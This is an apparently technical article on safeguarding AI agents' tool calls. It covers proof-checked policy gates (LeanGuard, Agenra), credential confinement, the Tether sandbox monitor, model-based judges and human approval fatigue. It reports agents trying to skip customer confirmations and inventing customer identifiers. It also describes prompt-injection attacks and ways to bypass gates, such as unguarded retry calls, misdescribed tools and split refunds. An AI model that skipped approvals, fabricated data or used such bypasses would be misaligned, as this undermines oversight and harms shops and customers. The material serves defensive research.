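Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The policies for these businesses contain 45 rules for 43 tools. Five versions of the open model Qwen each attempted 278 tasks, with and without the gate. In 28 of the 1,390 runs without the gate, the agents executed a total of at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed the application's data, compared with none in the runs with it.

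The zero follows from the design, as the researchers acknowledge, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it has allowed. The count of 33 leaves out missing approvals, which makes it less relevant to review gates. The researchers obtained it by replaying recorded runs, and a replay can't determine whether a customer had consented. In the runs with the gate, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, of which 338 would have changed data without the customer's confirmation. The 338 calls are better evidence than the 33 that these agents try to skip an approval step, although they include repeated attempts at the same action.

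The gate reduced task completion on τ²-bench less when its denials included more information. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate. With the gate, they completed 68.9% when they learned only that the call had not run, a statistically significant drop. When they also learned which rule they had broken and received a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly lower than without the gate. However, success in the shop tasks still fell by 7.9 percentage points.

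The results look much worse on DTap, a benchmark that tests whether attackers can manipulate agents through text. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks placed directly in the agent's instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agent permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything, and no reviewer was available to approve a change. Any task that required a booking, a trade or an email therefore failed, and success on benign tasks in travel, finance and legal work fell to zero.

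Benign success stayed at about 75% on telecom tasks, which rarely require changes. In the medical tasks, the gate refused to let agents register patients, which accounts for half of the 1,918 benign cases that agents solved only without the gate. The fall from 53.1% to 12.5% thus mainly measures the effect of withholding approvals. The 5.9% figure probably overstates the protection that a normal deployment would get, since an agent that can't write anything can't do much harm. The DTap experiment also didn't test how LeanGuard handles a change that a reviewer has properly approved.

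In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the gate, LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data. The harm was in the agent's replies, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. The refund agent could likewise promise a customer $400 that it cannot pay. If the shop considers such a promise binding, sending a message is also a sensitive action.

Because the rules are programs, a computer can also search for a permitted call similar to one they deny. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search reduces a proposed expense of 70 to 40. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 denials caused by the call's arguments, typically within 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran it only on recorded denials, so no agent has acted on its suggestions. If the rules limited each call instead of the total, the search would help an agent split a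 large refund into small ones.

### When the permissions change

A proof about one policy may no longer apply after somebody edits the policy. *Agenra* deals with permissions that an agent uses up, such as permission to send one message. Its monitor checks the permissions in order and counts the call against the first one that fits and has uses left. Under this method, even a more generous permission can break a workflow that used to succeed.

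Suppose the refund agent may issue one credit and one refund per complaint, and the shop then widens the first permission to cover either:

| Sequence of calls | Old: one credit, then one refund | New: one credit or refund, then one refund |
|---|---|---|
| credit, refund | allows both | allows both |
| refund, credit | allows both | denies the credit |
| refund, refund | denies the second refund | allows both |

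In the middle row, the refund uses up the widened permission, and the remaining permission doesn't cover credit. The change has broken a legitimate workflow and made a double refund possible. A developer who tested only the first sequence would notice neither problem.

*Agenra* separates these two effects. Let Old and New be the sets of call sequences that each policy allows, and Bad the set of forbidden sequences. The change preserves existing workflows if Old ⊆ New, and it is safe if New ∩ Bad = ∅. Neither property implies the other. For example, if the shop adds a second refund permission at the end of the list, every old workflow still succeeds, but the agent can now pay twice.

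The method proves preservation by finding a relation between the counters under the old and new policies that holds at the start and after each call. Whenever the old policy can charge a call, the new policy must be able to charge it too. For a higher quota, the relation can be that each permission has at least as much capacity left under the new policy as under the old one. Induction then extends the proof to call sequences of every finite length, as it did for the refund gate.

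The designers tested the method on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves, including all 24 orders of four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 changes preserved the old workflows and 30 did not. The method certified all 21 and none of the 30. The designers don't claim the collection is representative, and failing to certify a change does not by itself prove that the change breaks anything.

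Another case came from a real application, Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps. Its developers had raised a quota from five free messages to ten, and *Agenra* certified the change. In a small model with two chats, the old policy allowed 63 sequences of messages and the new one allowed 2,047, including all 63. The certificate does not show whether the other 1,984 are acceptable. The model also simplifies Dyad, which restores quota after a failed message and resets it over time.

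*Agenra* can check safety by searching for forbidden sequences up to a chosen length, using a model of the tools' possible results. If it finds none, it also looks for a sequence that completes the task. If there is no such sequence either, it reports "VACUOUS", meaning the policy is safe only because it prevents the agent from completing the task.

*Agenra* also has a theorem about approvals that closely matches the shop's requirement. Every protected call that runs has used up an approval for exactly that operation and those arguments, and no approval covers two calls, even if the tool fails. An approval for $120 therefore can't release $210. The proof is again by induction over steps, in which a reviewer adds an approval or a call uses one up.

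Different changes to an agent require different checks:

| Change | What remains valid | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new prompt | Proofs about the gate | Whether the agent still completes its tasks |
| New or edited rule | LeanGuard's theorem, which covers every policy | Whether the rule expresses what the owner wants, and any proof about that particular policy |
| Higher quota or wider permission | Old workflows, if *Agenra* certifies the change | Whether the newly possible sequences are safe |
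| New tool or new code in a tool | Proofs about the gate's own logic | The tool's effects and all paths to sensitive actions |
| New version of the harness | Proofs about the gate, if its code is the same | Whether every sensitive call still reaches the gate |

*Agenra* takes about a tenth of a second to check a permission change, so a team could run that check on every edit.

### What the proofs assume

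| Proof | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Refund invariant | Unapproved payments for a complaint never exceed $100 | The gate handles every payment, one at a time, and nothing else can change its records except the reviewer's screen |
| Finite-state check | No branch violates the formula | The machine includes everything the harness can do |
| LeanGuard | The agent can't cause a change that the policy denies | The adapter reports the data faithfully, and every consequential call reaches the monitor |
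| *Agenra*, changed permissions | Every old workflow still succeeds | Each task starts fresh, calls run one at a time, and services return the same results under both policies |
| *Agenra*, approvals | Each protected call uses up its own approval | Only trusted code issues approvals, calls run one at a time, and every protected call reaches the monitor |

Running calls one at a time ensures that each check reads up-to-date counters. Suppose t is 40 and two $60 refunds arrive together. If both checks read t before either updates it, each computes a total of 100 and lets its refund through, and the customer receives a total of $160 without approval. *Agenra* uses a lock to prevent this.

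LeanGuard's guarantee also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the τ²-bench tests, another model simulated the confirmation screen. When the researchers examined 88 runs that a model judge had flagged despite the gate, they found some incorrectly generated confirmations, so the gate had correctly checked a false record.

For an auditor, the most important assumption in LeanGuard's theorem is that every consequential call reaches the monitor. This property, called complete mediation, is what the search for unguarded paths was meant to establish, so the theorem can't serve as evidence that no such path exists. If a retry routine in the harness calls `pay` directly, the payment skips the gate, even though the theorem remains true and every recorded decision is correct.

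A call can also reach the monitor under a misleading description. The model's calls to `close_complaint` would all pass through LeanGuard, but if the policy describes that tool as only adding a note, the gate would not stop it from making a $400 goodwill payment. *Agenra* demonstrated this problem with a tool that performed more deletions than its declaration listed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

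The proof simplifies the path search. The auditor only has to confirm that each path goes through the gate and that the gate receives an accurate description of the action, instead of finding the approval test on each path and working out whether that test is correct.

### Cheaper proofs and the remaining weak point

Until recently, few companies could afford computer-checked proofs, because experts took months or years to write them. AI has lowered the cost considerably. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers for any n above 2. Mathematicians had expected this work to take years. Dozens of agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person.

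Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model had reproduced the proof with general tools instead of the specialised platform used for the September proof. Formalising the theorem took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A larger team can finish sooner without doing less work, so the amount of text the agents produce is a better guide to cost than time. The September proof took about six billion output tokens, the units in which companies charge for text a model produces. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, those tokens would cost $240,000, or about two cents per line of the proof, not counting the text the agents read.

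Proofs about a gate are much smaller. The three policies that Sankar and colleagues wrote for τ²-bench total 583 lines, which would cost about $11 at the same rate. This comparison is rough because policies and mathematical proofs are different kinds of text, but the cost of generating the Lean code should no longer be a serious obstacle for most gates.

Deciding what to prove is still difficult. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short, and mathematicians agree on it. Anthropic could use a program to confirm that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's standard mathematical library. The shop has no such reference for its refund rule. If a model mistranslates the refund limit, it can still produce a valid proof of the wrong rule.

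Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand. They note that the proofs don't catch mistakes or omissions from this step, and that the rules cover only those parts of the original policies that a gate on tool calls can enforce. Two rules were also stricter than the original policies, and 164 of the calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench broke only those two rules.

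*Agenra* gives an example of a policy with a missing rule. In its main test case, an agent has to remove confidential fields from a private report and send the result to Alice. The policy required the text of the message to come from the tool that removes those fields, but it didn't require the tool's input to be the report. An attacker's document could go through the same tool and then to Alice, using up the permission meant for the report. Adding one rule closed the gap and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the task. The monitor had correctly enforced the old policy as written, so someone had to compare the policy with the task to find the missing rule.

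## Putting the check where the action takes effect

Even a correct gate can't stop a call that bypasses it, and nobody can be sure of finding every such call in code that loads tools at run time. The shop can rely less on finding them all if only one small program can make payments. A forgotten retry routine elsewhere could still call `pay`, but the payment would fail.

### Confining the credential

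A payment provider acts on a request only if the request carries a credential, such as a secret key. If the harness holds the key, any code in the harness can pay. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend credential confinement, in which a separate program, the commit adapter, holds the key and the agent cannot access it. The agent asks the adapter for a payment, and the adapter contacts the provider only after checking the approval. Every path to a payment therefore passes through the adapter (in graph terms, the adapter dominates the payment), including paths in code that nobody has analysed.

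In the past, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the login that authorised it. An agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can go ahead without the review.

There are several ways to keep the credential away from the agent. The system can give the adapter a short-lived token that works for only one transaction, one step and one version of the item. Network rules can stop the agent's machine from reaching the payment provider except through a proxy that checks approvals. Or the operating system can hide the credential from the agent's tools and let them request the action through only one channel. An attacker who takes over the agent can then prevent payments but can't make one without a valid approval. This protection still depends on being able to trust the adapter and the services that validate the plan, manage transactions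 and record approvals.

A gate inside the agent's own software is easier to install but weaker. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that developers add with two lines of code. It patches the libraries through which the harness talks to the model, so that each tool call waits for a decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in its designers' test set, wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But Yuan and colleagues say it does not protect against calls made outside the patched libraries. The retry routine makes that kind of call, so the auditor would still have to search for it.

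With confinement, the auditor instead looks for every credential that can produce the effect. For refunds, that may be a single key. The shop can replace it with a new key that only the adapter receives, which disables any forgotten copies of the old one. Store credit is harder to confine because it exists only in the shop's own database. If the tool that looks up orders uses a database account that can also change customers' balances, the agent may be able to grant credit without going through the adapter.

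### The four conditions of a guarded commit

The adapter also needs a way to recognise a valid approval. In the guarded-commit design, each decision becomes a record in a ledger that programs can add to but not alter. The record includes a hash of the approved item, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the item changes. Before acting, the adapter checks four conditions:

| Condition | What must be true | Example of a failure |
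|---|---|---|
| Path coverage | The run followed a path in the validated plan and passed a gate of the kind that path requires | The run took the credit route with only a refund approval |
| Pinned policy | The decision used the policy version and ledger state fixed when the transaction began | The reviewer applied last month's refund rules |
| Same item | The item about to take effect has the hash in the approval record | The agent changed the amount after the review |
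| Valid reuse or automation | An earlier decision fits the present case, or an automatic rule has passed its declared checks | The earlier reviewer no longer has authority to approve refunds |

If the agent revises an approved $120 refund to $210, the third condition fails because the hash of the new draft doesn't match the record. The adapter blocks the payment, and the workflow can request a new review.

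The reviewer may also change the draft while approving it, for example by lowering a payment from $120 to $90. The record then contains three hashes, H_pre, H_Δ and H_post, for the original draft, the change and the result. Before writing the record, the system applies the change to the original and confirms that it produces the result. The adapter will pay only the version whose hash is H_post, so nobody can use this approval to pay the original $120 or any later revision.

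If the payment request fails after the approval is recorded, the adapter retries it with an identifier derived from that record. This prevents a duplicate payment only if the provider recognises the identifier.

None of the four conditions rechecks the customer's account. The adapter still pays if the customer's bank reverses the original charge after the approval, because the refund draft, the path and the policy all stay the same. To prevent this, the shop would have to include the state of the order in what the adapter compares, as LeanGuard does with its confirmations.

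The evidence for the design comes from old records, not from a working deployment. Bindschaedler and colleagues built ledger entries from 271,035 recorded decisions about code changes written by agents, machine translations for Wikipedia and suggestions to writers. Replay reproduced the item's recorded hash in all 252,386 cases where the data included the item. This shows that such records can preserve what someone approved, but not that an adapter would stop an unapproved action.

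They also generated 999 workflow plans without cycles to test the program that checks gate placement. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan with an injected fault. The faults were missing gates, gates of the wrong kind and gates on only some branches. This is a useful test of the algorithm, but it covers only the faults they had thought of. They acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone could bypass the gate in practice, whether the credential stays confined or whether the adapter is secure.

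In the same records, one automatic rule let short, low-risk translations through if they passed certain checks, which avoided another 8.2% of reviews. In roughly 63% of those cases, the recorded human decision differed from the rule's. If the policy permits such a rule, an action can satisfy all four conditions even though a person would have changed it.

### Finding out what a command does

Confinement works well when the sensitive action needs its own credential. But many agents also have a shell, a general tool for running commands, which can delete files or send data without a separate credential. It may be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

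*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, runs the command in isolation to find out what it does. It puts a disposable layer over the real files, so the command changes only a temporary copy. A tracer records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. A proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether uses these records to infer a sequence of abstract actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the changes. The proxy has to allow or block each network request while the command is running, because a request can't be taken back once it has reached another company.

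Tether also remembers where data came from. Every file r has a label σ(r), which is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in ascending order, and the agent has a label T for everything it has read. Writing a ⊔ b for the higher of two labels, a simplified version of the rules is:

- Reading r changes T to T ⊔ σ(r).
- Writing to r from what the agent has read changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T.
- Copying r to d changes σ(d) to σ(r).
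- Uploading r to an outside website is allowed only if T ⊔ σ(r) is Public.

Suppose an agent uploads a public report, overwrites it with a sensitive inventory and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second because the overwrite changed the report's label to Sensitive.

A monitor that keeps only a log of past events needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns to recognise every chain of up to k copies, where m is the number of kinds of copying action. With three kinds of copying action and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies would still go undetected. If the data instead carries a label that moves with it when it is copied, a single rule covers chains of any length.

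The policy used in the tests has 24 rules. The researchers proved seven invariants about it in Lean, for any starting state and for allowed traces of any length:

| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data never reach an agent that starts without any |
| No tainted escalation | After reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data, the agent can't gain administrator privileges |
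| System integrity | The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After reading such data, the agent can't use those exceptions, except for cache files |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stay local, and sensitive data reach only local machines and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data go to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | If the task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts only those, local machines and the application's services |

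The proofs cover the abstract actions but not the step from system calls to those actions, which is part of the trusted base. Random and adversarial testing exposed gaps in that step, and after repairs no attack in the final test succeeded.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. In 57 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted an outside host that the task didn't mention, and a person might well have wanted to be asked first.

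This result covers only "in scope" runs, meaning those in which Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so the false alarm rate on unfamiliar work could be higher than 4.7%.

Tether would not replace the commit adapter in the shop. It currently decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests, so in real use it could detect that a command contacts the payment provider but not read the amount. Its policies also can't count actions yet, so they can't enforce a total limit of $100.

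### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor has limits. Suppose it observes a run step by step and can only let the run continue or stop it. Let A be the set of finite traces that it lets continue. The complete runs it permits are then

G = {σ : σ[..i] ∈ A for every i}

If a run is outside G, one of its beginnings is outside A, so every run with that beginning is also outside G. This is Schneider's definition of a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Tether.

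Rules about the flow of secrets are not safety properties, so a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule in their place, such as denying uploads after the agent has read the shop's fraud list. The stricter rule also blocks harmless runs. In 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms, a command such as a text search had opened secret files, and Tether had to treat the agent as if it had read their contents.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Every complaint gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected at the deadline, but stopping the agent won't produce an answer. "Never add a hidden flaw to the shop's website" is also a safety property, but the system calls that add a flaw look the same as those for any other edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

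Attacks of this last kind are common in the benchmarks. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require judging the content, which no formal runtime monitor can do. They don't make clear whether these are shares of all replayable runs or only of those left out of the main test. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block these operations, but it can't yet analyse what happens inside them.

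### Asking a model to judge

A language model can judge content, and some companies already use one as a gate. In Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a model reviews each tool call and blocks those it considers dangerous. Sistla and colleagues tested an open-source implementation on the same runs as Tether:

| Gate | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
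| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and could reach different verdicts on the same run. But the comparison favours Tether because it leaves out runs that Tether can't model, including those that require judging content. The results also differ by benchmark. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy caught 143 of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%.

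The shop could require both gates to allow an action. This would stop everything that either gate stops, and on runs like these it would block at most 4.7% + 9.7% = 14.4% of the harmless ones.

Most alarms would probably still be false, because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a gate that catches every attack and blocks 4.7% of harmless runs raises about 48 alarms per 1,000 runs, only one of them real. If a person has to check each alarm, the false ones add to approval fatigue.

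### What a refusal costs the agent

A gate may also prevent useful work. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" in a survey reporting that agents completed few tasks safely even though controls blocked 94% of unsafe actions. The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason to attribute the low completion rate to the gate. It tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In one version, the harness executed every call immediately. In another, the same model planned each step and then checked, as a verifier, whether the proposed action followed the company's policy. A task counted as safe only if the agent never skipped an identity check, never acted without the required confirmation and never made up data such as a customer number.

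| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding it did not reduce the rate in any row. A third version, whose verifier had no access to the policy, gave similar results, including the only rate above 5% (5.3%). The agents were poor at following the rules. In the retail tasks, over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations involved invented identifiers. In one case it made up a name and postcode for a customer who didn't want to share any details, and the simulated shop accepted them.

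The 94% figure is the share of improper calls that the verifier rejected for only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to the agents finding other unsafe routes, but the experiment doesn't establish this as the cause.

The verifier was not a full review gate either, because the harness was designed to execute the last attempt anyway after three rejections in a row. Only 28 runs reached that point, so this had little effect on the results. An agent that handles real money should stop after the third rejection instead.

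The clearest drawback was that the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although part of the increase comes from the planning step. Rejections did little visible harm to task completion. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in runs with rejections but no technical errors, compared with 21.3% in runs with neither.

LeanGuard's results also suggest that a gate need not prevent much useful work. The agents that Sankar and colleagues tested on a related benchmark completed almost as many tasks with the gate as without it when its denials included explanations. Those agents were far better at the tasks to begin with, and the gate applied fixed rules instead of using a small model. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

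### What a human approval is worth

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve most routine commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Measuring attention requires inserting a request that the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic tested permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

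People also added little to the model's judgement. Auto Mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These rates show how much an approval should reassure the shop. Let c be the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses and f the share of safe requests that the same reviewer refuses. After an approval,

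odds of danger = odds before the review × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

If a reviewer refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests (c = 13.6%) and no safe ones (f = 0), an approval lowers the odds that a request is dangerous by only 13.6%. When one request in 100 is dangerous, about one in 116 approved requests still is. If the reviewer still refuses no safe requests but catches only 5% of dangerous ones, about one in 105 approved requests is dangerous. If a reviewer refuses safe and dangerous requests equally often, an approval doesn't change the odds.

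Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making Auto Mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so a shop manager who is responsible for the money might pay more attention. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers' attention fell during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

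Reviewers did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants reviewed every action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

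The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants also stopped fewer excessive actions. With rules, 148 of the 245 excessive actions went ahead, so participants stopped about 40%, compared with about 60% for those who reviewed every action. The rules settled few decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140. A person approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead at the time, so fewer prompts don't by themselves make people more careful.

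Even the better group in Yan's experiment let through about four in ten excessive actions. Its success rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because the tasks were different and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. But Yan's prompts also described everyday consequences, while a coding agent's prompts often show only a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products are a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of file incidents, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31, prompts didn't explain the effects (some reports involved both).

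People seem to look harder at a description of what will happen than at a single permission request. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the difference doesn't reflect attention alone. Still, trial execution could show a reviewer that `python3 setup.py` will delete 40 files and contact an unknown website, which the command alone doesn't reveal.

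People who get too many prompts may also turn the gate off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. An auditor should treat every such setting as an unguarded path, even if the code and the workflow graph are correct.

The refund agent could leave payments within the limit to a fixed rule and send only larger ones to a person. The reviewer's screen should show the order, the amount, everything the customer has already received and whether the shop could reverse the payment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and monitoring for poor-quality approvals. To measure its own c, the shop can occasionally insert a refund request that the reviewer should refuse, with the adapter set never to pay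 it.

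## Measuring what the tests have covered

Developers can test the reviewer by submitting a refund request that it should refuse. The gate's software also needs tests that submit an unapproved payment and check that no money moves. Such tests seem to be rare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern requirements such as security, performance or policy compliance. It also notes that developers have no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has enough tests.

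Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a defined set of items that the tests exercise. Depending on which items they count, high coverage can be very weak evidence that no execution path skips a review gate.

### What each measure counts

The gate in the shop's refund tool takes up two lines of a short Python function:

```python
1  def issue_refund(order, amount):
2      if amount > 100 and not approved(order, amount):
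3          return "Approval needed"
4      return pay(order, amount)
```

Suppose the developers test it with two unapproved refunds, one of $40, which should go through, and one of $150, which should not. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. The $40 test runs lines 2 and 4 and the $150 test runs lines 2 and 3, so together they reach 100%. Branch coverage is the share of each condition's outcomes that the tests produce. The condition on line 2 is false for $40 and true for $150, so branch coverage is also 100%. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the code that the tests take. This function has only two routes and the tests take both, so path coverage is 100% as well.

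A developer could still raise the limit on line 2 to $120 without failing either test, because neither uses an amount between $100 and $120. Coverage also doesn't depend on what a test checks. If the $150 test only confirms that the tool returns without an error, it would pass even if the refund went out.

Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that the tests have called. State coverage is the share of possible situations that have occurred in the tests, where a situation includes facts such as whether an approval is waiting and how much the agent has already paid. If the gate keeps a running total, two $60 refunds can start on the same path and differ only in the stored total.

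| Measure | What 100% would show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Tests have run every line | A condition may have had only one outcome |
| Branch | Every condition has been both true and false | Some combinations of outcomes may be untested |
| Path | Tests have taken every route through the code | The gate may decide wrongly for other amounts on the same route |
| Tool | The agent has called every tool | Calls in another order, or with other amounts, may skip review |
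| State | Every situation in the chosen list has occurred | The list may omit a fact that matters, such as the approved amount |

Line, branch and path coverage also can't reveal a missing gate, because it has no code to count. The shop's `close_complaint` tool pays customers without approval. Its code has no conditions, so a single test of a $5 goodwill payment gives it 100% line, branch and path coverage.

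Tool coverage can be especially misleading. Suppose the agent has five tools: look_up_order, send_message, request_approval, issue_refund and issue_credit. One test that calls each of them once reaches 100%. But the number of possible call sequences of length one to ten is

5 + 5² + 5³ + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030

At one sequence per second, running all the sequences would take 141 days, and that would cover only one choice of arguments for each call. If every payment is above $100, every request for approval succeeds, and each approval covers one payment, only 932,070 of the sequences are acceptable. The other 11,274,960, about 92% of the total, contain a payment that the gate should stop. The single test could reach full tool coverage with an acceptable sequence, without making the gate block a payment.

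### How well developers test their harnesses

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the tests of ten widely used open-source agents. They concentrated on harness code that depends on the model's output, since this code determines what happens to a proposed tool call. To isolate it, they marked every statement that calls a model and followed its output through the program, as in taint analysis. They also included code that runs only when a condition on the output is met. This code made up 22.35% of the agents' lines on average, but 31.71% of their branches, so it has more branches per line than the rest.

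They also measured how well the tests detect faults. Mutation tools make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error such as a changed comparison. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
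| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

All figures in the table are for model-dependent code. On average, the tests missed about two thirds of the deliberate errors. In 38.36% of cases no test ran the altered code, and in another 25.92% tests ran it but still passed. If both percentages are shares of all the deliberate errors, as the totals suggest, the tests detected only about 56% of the errors in code they ran.

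Kimi Code, a coding agent, probably does best because its developers built reusable test components. Its tests can replace the model with a script that produces valid tool calls and can simulate the services the agent contacts. Tests for the general-purpose agent OpenClaw also use many such stand-ins, but developers must assemble them separately for each situation. Xiong and colleagues conclude that reaching deep harness code requires realistic data and a realistic history of earlier steps. For example, a test of a payment retry needs a run in which a payment has already timed out.

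They then sampled 700 conditions from this code and checked whether tests had exercised every outcome of each. They sorted the conditions once by purpose and once by the kind of decision, so the categories below overlap:

| Kind of condition | Number sampled | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Policy guards | 30 | 15 (50.00%) |
| Handling of tool calls | 165 | 63 (38.18%) |
| Size or threshold checks | 107 | 20 (18.69%) |
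| Error recovery | 51 | 9 (17.65%) |
| Orchestration | 98 | 14 (14.29%) |
| All conditions | 700 | 179 (25.57%) |

Policy guards, the closest category to review gates, had the best coverage, although a sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because a test can easily replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny" on command. Such a test shows that the harness enforces a denial, but it never runs the code that decides whether to deny. In the shop, it would replace `approved` on line 2 and so could not detect a function that ignores the amount.

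Orchestration, which controls the order of an agent's steps, had the worst coverage, with no test exercising any outcome for 62 of its 98 conditions. Error recovery was almost as bad. An auditor of review gates would want the most tests in these two areas, because retries, restarts and handoffs between agents are typical places for a path to bypass a gate.

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which looks for untested model-dependent code and uses a language model to write tests for it. They instruct the model to create realistic conditions and let it look up the definitions it needs. With GPT-5-mini and two hours per project, HarnessTester raised average line coverage of this code by 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41. The share of orchestration conditions with every outcome tested rose from 14.29% to 41.84%. On OpenClaw, the largest of the programs, the mutation score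 rose by only 0.39 points.

HarnessTester also found 122 real bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69. For example, in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, a filter meant to remove secrets from saved records missed some. The reported totals are by project, so they don't show how many bugs affected approvals.

In a separate test on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester, which had better coverage, detected 43, while the best existing test generator detected two. HarnessTester still missed 207, even though the researchers had told it which functions or classes contained them.

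### AgentAssay's five measures

Code coverage ignores the model, the prompt and the order of tool calls. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures for agents, each calculated from the traces of test runs:

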